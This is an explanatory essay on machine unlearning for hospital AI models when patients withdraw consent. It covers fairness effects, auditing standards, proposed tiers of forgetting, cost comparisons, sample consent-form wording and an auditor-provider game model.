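Random withdrawals remove a similar share of records from every group. The Boston dataset has 54,831 records, of which 1,580 belong to Asian patients. Withdrawing 548 records, or 1% of the total, at random would remove about 16 from this group, while withdrawing all 548 from this group would remove more than a third of its data.

Real withdrawals can easily cluster in one community, because a news story or a broken promise may upset that community much more than others. Porter and colleagues describe an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that collectively withdraws approval for a diabetes model to use its data. They also warn that forgetting one group's melanomas could make a skin-cancer model less accurate for people with similar skin.

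In the prostate study, even perfect forgetting greatly reduced performance on one type of scan. The withdrawn hospital held fewer than a tenth of the scans, but it had all the coil scans. On coil scans that were not in their training data, the original model scored 81.8 and the retrained model scored 62.2. Scores for the other hospitals fell by almost nothing, so their average would have hidden the drop.

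Approximate methods can add to this loss or behave unpredictably. In Davoudi and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training kept the model's score on retained patients at about 0.9 out of 1 when up to 15% of patients withdrew at random. The score was roughly 0.4 to 0.7 when the patients who withdrew all had the same kind of disease. But the method that had made the model repeat itself did better when the withdrawn patients shared a disease than when they were random.

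At the hypothetical hospital, suppose 20 of the 60 people who withdraw come from the 40 patients with a rare disease. The model loses half its examples of that disease, although only 0.06% of all patients have withdrawn. If the hospital has 20 cases for testing and the model detects 80% of them, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a considerable decline in detection could look like chance. No unlearning method can replace the missing examples, and the hospital may have to recruit new patients or warn doctors not to rely on the model for this disease.

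### One patient, many records

Researchers often count medical data by image or hospital stay, but a person who withdraws consent expects the hospital to remove all of her data. The patients in the Forget-MI study had about four X-rays each. If researchers remove 10% of images at random, a patient with four images has a 34% chance of losing at least one, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four. The model can still recognise her from any images that remain, so this kind of test measures the removal of individual images rather than of patients.

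The remaining records can also help someone recover the missing ones. Wu and colleagues removed single report sections or imaging studies, then asked the model for the missing text while naming the hospital, patient and study. Its answers scored between 36 and 47. When they removed all the data from a patient or hospital, the answers scored between 33 and 41. The ranges overlap, and some answers may have been guesses, but the results favour removing everything that belongs to a patient. The hypothetical hospital would therefore need to find her scans, notes and letters under every patient number she has had, and divide data by patient when it tests the result.

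### Genomes and relatives

One person's genetic information cannot be completely separated from other people's, because full siblings share about half their DNA on average and identical twins share nearly all of it.

Suppose the woman's brother, who left his data in, has a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000 and that one faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause. If a model reveals that he inherited the faulty copy, the chance that she has it too rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2, and the chance for a first cousin rises to about 1 in 8. Anyone who knows the family can work this out, even if the model retains nothing from her own genome.

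As with his notes, retraining without her data doesn't change this. An auditor has to keep the relatives' genomes in the reference models, or they may mistake what the model learned from her brother's genome for a trace of her own data.

### How close are these tests to a real withdrawal?

These experiments removed far more data than a hospital normally would. Even the smallest forget set in the fairness study, 1% of the records, would be 1,000 patients at the hypothetical hospital instead of 60. Wu and colleagues removed a quarter of their patients. *Adaptive feature unlearning for trustworthy medical imaging privacy* (2026) is a partial exception because it lists the forgetting of single entries among its subjects. However, it audits forgetting by how far features separate, and a reference model wouldn't necessarily separate a withdrawn patient's scan from the others.

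Other tests measure whether a model can forget a whole class, which one patient's withdrawal doesn't normally require. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) changed 0.19% of a clinical language model's weights and reduced its F1 score on a chosen class to 0.0004.

The studies also used convenient data. Several use MIMIC, a public collection from one Boston medical centre, and none of the people in their forget sets had asked for their data to be removed. Davoudi and colleagues took their notes from published case reports, which may already have been in the general-purpose language model's training data before they fine-tuned it.

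The researchers could verify forgetting more easily than a patient could, because they had the training data and could retrain models for comparison. Even so, the fairness and Forget-MI studies relied on simple membership classifiers, so their evidence that a method failed is more convincing than their evidence that one worked. The evidence of failure is especially convincing where a method left far more traces of the data in the model than retraining did.

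The hypothetical hospital could run a more realistic test on its own data. Before its next scheduled retraining, it could apply a fast method to the current model for that year's withdrawn patients. For a fair comparison, it would then need to retrain on the same remaining patients before adding new ones. Comparing the two models could reveal a large loss of accuracy or an obvious trace of the withdrawn data before the hospital relied on the fast method for patients.

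## What tiers of forgetting could be promised and audited?

Biobanks let people choose between several levels of withdrawal and tell them what each level leaves in place. A hospital could do something similar for its models. The four tiers proposed below combine biobank practice with the methods and tests described so far. No hospital or regulator appears to use them, and no published proposal seems to contain all four, though several argue for parts of the scheme.

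| Tier | What the hospital promises | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| No future training | No training run that starts after you withdraw will use your records | Your records' influence on every existing model, with no end date |
| Gone by a set date | By a stated date, we will use only models trained from the start without your records | Their influence on the current models until that date |
| Influence removed | Within a stated time, we will change the current model until it meets a stated standard of forgetting | Whatever influence the standard allows |
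| Retrain or retire | We will stop using the current model at once, and replace it only with one trained without your records | Nothing in the models we run |

Each tier includes the promises in the rows above it. The tiers are ordered more by speed than by thoroughness, because "Gone by a set date" ends in exact unlearning, while a quick change to the current model may leave some influence behind. "Influence removed" therefore makes most sense as a stopgap until the next full retraining.

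All four tiers concern only the influence of the patient's own records, so none of them stops a model from inferring her diagnosis from her brother's notes.

### The records a hospital has to keep

To honour any of these promises, the hospital has to know which models used a patient's records. Porter and colleagues want it to keep a registry of every model version and where it runs, and a lineage record linking each version to its training data. They also want append-only logs, in which staff can add entries but can't alter old ones. Their proposal is an expert argument, and they have not tested such a system.

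Kumar and Varshney (2026) reach a similar position in *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* for cosmetic surgery, where developers train models on patients' photographs. They want every dataset to have a steward who tracks consent and honours withdrawals, and a curator who documents each version. They argue that until medicine has workable unlearning procedures, a consent form should at least guarantee removal from future retraining (the "No future training" tier) and disclose the data's influence on existing models as a remaining risk.

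The main evidence for that tier is a manifest for each training run. It lists the coded number of every record, a hash of every file and the starting weights. Before each run, the data steward compares the manifest with the list of withdrawals. Later, an inspector picks some runs, recalculates the hashes from the files, and searches for copies of withdrawn patients' scans and notes under other numbers. One withdrawn record in a later run shows that the promise was broken. The patient can't inspect the manifest herself, since it would reveal who else is in the data, but the inspector can tell her whether her records are there.

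Someone outside the hospital should hold the manifest's hash. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a training system that keeps such records, and warns that anyone who controls both a file and its recorded hash can change both. The manifest is itself sensitive, so Abdullah X suggests replacing the record numbers with codes that only a secret key can link to people. The records need little storage. For a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the training log and manifest took 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its training state.

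The promise "gone by a set date" needs two more records, a retirement date for each model version and a server log of which weights processed each scan. If the old weights process a scan after that date, the hospital has broken its promise. The hospital's server could automatically block a model from loading after its retirement date, much as UK Biobank's platform cuts off access to files that contain withdrawn participants until the research team completes an update.

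A clean manifest can still be misleading if the hospital trains next year's model starting from this year's weights. The new run would use none of the withdrawn patient's records, but their influence would carry over from the old weights. This could easily happen by accident, since clinical models are often fine-tuned repeatedly. The inspector therefore has to trace the starting weights back to a point before any training on her data.

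The hospital also needs an earlier version of the model to fall back on if an update proves unsafe. It could keep the old version sealed for, say, 30 days after the new one enters service, and include those days when it sets the date it promises patients. If the new model failed after that, radiologists would have to read scans without it until the hospital had a safe replacement.

### Setting a standard for the current model

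"Influence removed" means little until the hospital says how it will measure the result. For a certified method, it might promise a combined ε of at most 1 and a combined δ of at most one in a million for all patients who have withdrawn since the last full retraining. An independent auditor would check that the proof's conditions hold for this model and that the hospital ran the procedure. The auditor would also attack the model, and if the attack showed that ε must be above 1, it would refute the promise. Checking the conditions is essential because Sarmasarkar and colleagues got their worst result from a method whose certificate didn't apply to the network they tested.

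An approximate method has to be judged by a fixed set of tests. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may present verification results selectively, so the hospital should publish the tests and pass marks before it changes the model. Tiwary and colleagues argue that when a person asks for deletion, the provider owes her evidence about her particular data. But their own method shows that a provider can train a model to do well on a chosen audit score, so someone other than the hospital should choose the tests.

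In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) offer a usable pattern for language models. Before judging any unlearning method, they run their membership test on models retrained without the forget set. A score of 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish texts in the forget set from texts the model never saw. They accept the test only if the retrained models' scores average between 0.45 and 0.55.

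This precaution proved necessary. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts and then retrained them without 200 of those texts. On one benchmark, the retrained models scored 0.122 and 0.257, so a provider that had removed the data would have wrongly failed the test. When they replaced the second model's comparison texts with unused texts from the same pool as the forgotten ones, its score rose to 0.523, so the original comparison texts had probably been a poor match. An auditor at the hospital could make the same mistake by comparing cancer patients who had withdrawn consent with healthy patients.

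Once a test has passed this check, the unlearned model has to meet three standards:

- its own membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55;
- its error on the forgotten texts rises by at least half as much as retraining would raise it, while its error on the retained texts changes by no more than a fifth of that amount;
- its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by no more than 10% on retained texts and on new ones.

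To apply the second standard, the auditor calculates:

shift = (error after unlearning − error before) / (error on forgotten texts after retraining − error on forgotten texts before)

Suppose the text model's error on the withdrawn notes is 1.0 before unlearning, 1.4 after retraining and 1.3 after unlearning. The shift is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which passes. If unlearning also raises the model's error on the retained notes from 1.0 to 1.09, the shift on those notes is 0.09/0.4 = 0.225, and the model fails. Perplexity on the retained notes rises by 9.4%, so the model would have passed on perplexity alone.

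A single model must meet all three standards, and a method passes only if it succeeds in every repeated run. Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods in a setting where the membership test was valid, and none passed. They also found that models that had become much worse on the retained texts would have passed on the membership score alone.

These pass marks are engineering choices, and they are rather lenient from a patient's point of view. A model that shifts only half as far as retraining would shift it could still retain a lot, and an average over 60 patients could hide the few with the strongest traces. The hospital should add separate tests for its most unusual patients and a relearning test for the text model. It also needs the clinical checks that Porter and colleagues list: accuracy, calibration (whether a predicted risk of 20% means that about 20% of such patients have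 the disease) and results for important groups of patients.

Even if the model passes, the hospital should fully retrain it after this quick fix, because Porter and colleagues have doubts about approximate methods when a patient has withdrawn consent.

### Retraining or retiring a model at once

Under "Retrain or retire", the hospital switches the model off on the day of the withdrawal. The server log shows whether any scans still went to the old weights. For the replacement, the hospital needs either a statement signed by a secure chip that the chip ran the training program on the listed files, or a training log complete enough for someone else to repeat the run.

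Abdullah X's system produces such a log. For every small batch, it notes which records went in, the random seed and the step size. To remove a person, it deletes their records from the training files, returns to a state saved before those records first appeared, and repeats the rest of the run with blanks in their place. In one test, the system removed 1,013 of 20,256 records from the training of the 2.8-billion-weight model, and the result matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit. An auditor with the same equipment could repeat the hospital's run and check whether the two files of weights are identical. The hospital would have to explain any difference.

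Each run used one graphics processor and a fixed set of software, so matching results would be harder to get for a model trained on many processors. The two runs also shared most of their code, so they could have shared a bug. And identical weights don't show that the hospital has deleted her records from its backups.

Repeating the run from a saved state rarely saves much computing. If training uses each record once, in random order, removing m records means repeating about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half the run for one record and 98% for 60. In the test, the repeat took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. If a scan model goes through its data 50 times, removing even one scan means repeating about 99% of the training, because that scan first appears during the first pass.

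### What the promises have to exclude

Trinity College Dublin's *Withdrawal from the biobank Policy V1* tells participants when withdrawal may not be possible. Its examples include published results, material that a collaborator already has, and anonymised results in a public database. A promise about models needs a similar list:

- **Published results.** A paper that reports the scan model's accuracy stays as it is, even if the patient's scan was in the training data.
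- **Downloaded weights.** The hospital can't delete a file from another clinic's computer. It can keep a list of the clinics that have the file, send them each new version and require them by contract to switch to it by a certain date. If it has published the weights, it can't do even that.
- **Derived models.** Versions that another clinic has fine-tuned or distilled can carry the patient's influence even though the clinic never had her records.

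The promise should exclude only what other people control. If the hospital made a smaller version of its scan model, it can replace that version too, so the promise should include it. Trinity College Dublin also lists cases where withdrawal might affect the statistical validity of an analysis. That is a reason to choose not to remove data, so a consent form should say "we will not" in those cases and keep "we cannot" for copies the hospital does not control.

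A hospital can keep the list of exclusions short by letting other clinics send scans to its model without giving them the weights. UK Biobank made a similar change to data access when it moved researchers to its own platform.

### How far the biobank comparison holds

Only one of UK Biobank's three withdrawal options, "No further use", matches any of the four tiers, and that tier is the weakest, "No future training". The other two, "No further contact" and "No further access", both let researchers train new models on the participant's existing records. Under "No further use", destroying the participant's samples and data makes later misuse harder, but the option includes no promise about existing models.

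UK Biobank undertakes to destroy "all information and samples you provided previously", which leaves room for dispute about models trained on that information. Its rules on AI class a model's weights as variables that researchers derived from the data, so a participant who provided her scans didn't provide the weights. An explicit sentence about derived models would settle whether the undertaking covers them.

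The comparison also fails because a tube of blood is a physical object, which a biobank's staff can watch being incinerated. A patient's influence on a model has no separate location, so nobody can watch it being removed. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) makes the same point about the law, which developed around records that people can find and erase. In all four tiers, the evidence is therefore about what the hospital did or how the new model behaves.

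The scan model is also trained on many patients' data together, so the hospital can't retire it for one patient and keep it for the rest. UK Biobank can destroy one participant's samples and keep contacting another because their samples are separate. It makes more sense for the hospital to set a tier for each model rather than for each patient, and to say when a patient can insist on a stricter one.

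### Sixty withdrawals at the hospital

Suppose the hospital closes its list of training records on 31 December each year and puts a new scan model into service by 31 January. Someone who withdraws on 1 January has just missed the list, so she waits 13 months. The average wait is about seven months. Suppose also that the computing for one full retraining costs £1,000 and clinical testing of any changed model costs £20,000. Both figures are invented, but testing could easily cost more than computing for a model of this size. The table compares the tiers if 60 patients withdraw during the year.

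| Arrangement | Extra versions a year | Extra cost a year | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No future training | 0 | £0 | No limit |
| Gone by a set date, yearly versions | 0 | £0 | 13 months |
| Gone by a set date, quarterly versions | 3 | £63,000 | 4 months |
| Influence removed, monthly batches | 11 | £220,000, plus the cost of checking the method | 2 months |
| Retrain or retire, for every withdrawal | Up to 60 | Up to £1.26 million | None, but the model would hardly ever be in use |

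The "Influence removed" tier is poor value here. Monthly retraining would cost £231,000, but a fast method would save at most £11,000 a year in computing. An auditor might need 200 shadow models to test that method, which could cost £200,000. A certified method might need fewer tests, but the hospital would probably have had to design its model around it. The tier could be good value for a model that costs millions to retrain.

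"Retrain or retire" is unworkable if the hospital offers it to everyone. With 60 withdrawals a year, one arrives about every six days, while a new version takes a month to prepare and test. The chance of a month without another withdrawal is less than 1%. Nearly every replacement would be out of date before it entered service, so the hospital would in effect have retired the model for good, to the detriment of the patients whose scans it helps to read.

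The hospital could keep that tier for serious cases, such as a record that staff used after the patient had withdrawn, or one that a test shows the model can reproduce. Two such cases a year would cost £42,000 and leave the radiologists without the model for about two months. Each new version would also leave out the data of every other patient who had withdrawn by then.

For everyone else, "Gone by a set date" with yearly versions seems the best choice, or quarterly versions if the hospital can afford them. The same dates can apply to any fine-tuning of the text model, and the hospital can delete a patient's notes from the retrieval store within days. The consent form might say:

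> You can withdraw at any time. From that day, we will not start training any model on your records. Within seven days, we will delete your notes from the store that our writing assistant searches. The models we use now may have learned from your records. We will not remove what they have learned, but we replace these models every year. If you withdraw by 31 December, we will stop using them by the following 31 January and delete them by 2 March. If we used your records in a model by mistake, or find that a model can reproduce them, we will stop using that model at once. We cannot change published results, or models that other organisations have already copied or built from ours. A new model may still work out something about you from other people's records, such as those of your relatives. An independent inspector checks every year that we have kept these promises and publishes the result.

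Behind the form, someone has to process each request. Porter and colleagues set out eight steps, which at this hospital might look like this:

1. Staff log the request and check that it comes from the patient or someone entitled to act for her.
2. They use the registry and lineage to find every model that trained on her records.
3. A committee decides whether those models can stay in use for now.
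4. It sets the level of proof it needs, how long a model may be out of service and how much accuracy it may lose.
5. It chooses a method and writes down why.
6. Engineers make the change on a separate system.
7. They run the tests fixed in advance, and go back to the committee if the model fails.
8. The hospital releases the new version, tells clinicians what changed and closes the case.

For ordinary withdrawals, the committee can make these decisions once a year for all 60 patients. The first two steps can't wait, because staff have to add the patient to the list before the next training run begins.

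### Would providers offer only the cheapest tier?

A provider free to choose its tier will often pick "No future training", which costs almost nothing and which patients may mistake for full deletion. Tiers could even make this choice look respectable, since a hospital that had done the minimum could say it complied with an official-sounding scheme.

A regulator, a research ethics committee or a hospital buying a model could require "Gone by a set date" as a minimum for any medical model that its provider retrains regularly. This adds little to the cost, since the provider will train a new version anyway. Porter and colleagues would put such terms into purchase contracts, with the supplier stating its removal method, the level of assurance and how long removal will take. Contract terms are particularly useful for a rented model, because the hospital has little influence after signing.

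Porter and colleagues worry that rich health systems will insist on models that can forget, while suppliers sell models that can't to countries unable to enforce such a requirement. But a strict minimum everywhere might put AI out of reach of those same countries. To reduce the cost, Porter and colleagues suggest shared tests and contract templates. A fixed replacement date should also be easier to enforce in a poorer health system than a certified ε, because an inspector can check it from files, without hundreds of shadow models.

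A worse problem is a provider that promises a strict tier and does sloppy work. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game. The provider chooses ε. A small ε costs it accuracy, by an amount proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people have withdrawn. The auditor chooses m, the number of inspections, and pays for each one. A provider that fails any inspection pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. If the auditor always uses the best possible test, the chance of catching the provider is approximately:

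1 − e^(−mε)

The auditor wants good unlearning but also wants fines to exceed the cost of inspections. The table shows the auditor's best choice if inspections are secret and the fine is 20 times the cost of one inspection.

| Provider's ε | Inspections | Chance of catching the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

Lin and colleagues describe an "audit paradox", in which an auditor can inspect less as more people withdraw their data. When more people withdraw, unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the provider unlearns less thoroughly, and careless unlearning takes fewer inspections to detect. In their simulations, this happened only when fines were large and people had withdrawn more than about 4% of the data. The hospital's 60 patients account for 0.06%, so its auditor should inspect more as withdrawals increase.

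Bigger fines and more inspections both improve unlearning, but with diminishing returns. In the simulations, most of the benefit came before the fine exceeded about twice the cost of an inspection. Lin and colleagues also prove that the auditor does better, by its own measure, if it announces the number of inspections beforehand. However, an auditor that cares mainly about income from fines will then announce fewer inspections, and the provider will unlearn less thoroughly. This is a good argument against funding auditors from fines. The auditor can announce the number of inspections while keeping secret which patients it will test, since a dishonest hospital could exploit that information.

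It is too early to base policy on the numbers from Lin and colleagues' model. They calibrated it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights, and they assume that the auditor knows how much accuracy the provider loses by unlearning. They also treat inspections as independent, while acknowledging that tests of the same model may share errors. This matters because any number of tests on one model amounts to a single larger test, which the definition of ε also limits. With ε at 0.1 and a negligible δ, a test that catches half of the unlearned models must also wrongly accuse at least 45% of honest providers. To do better, the auditor would need many separately unlearned models, but the hospital has only one in service.

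Enforcement may also be weaker in practice than in the model. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, 1.3% of European data protection investigations between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

These difficulties are a further reason to make "Gone by a set date" the minimum. An inspector who finds the old weights in use on 1 February doesn't have to estimate ε or allow for false alarms, and the hospital can't blame the result on chance.
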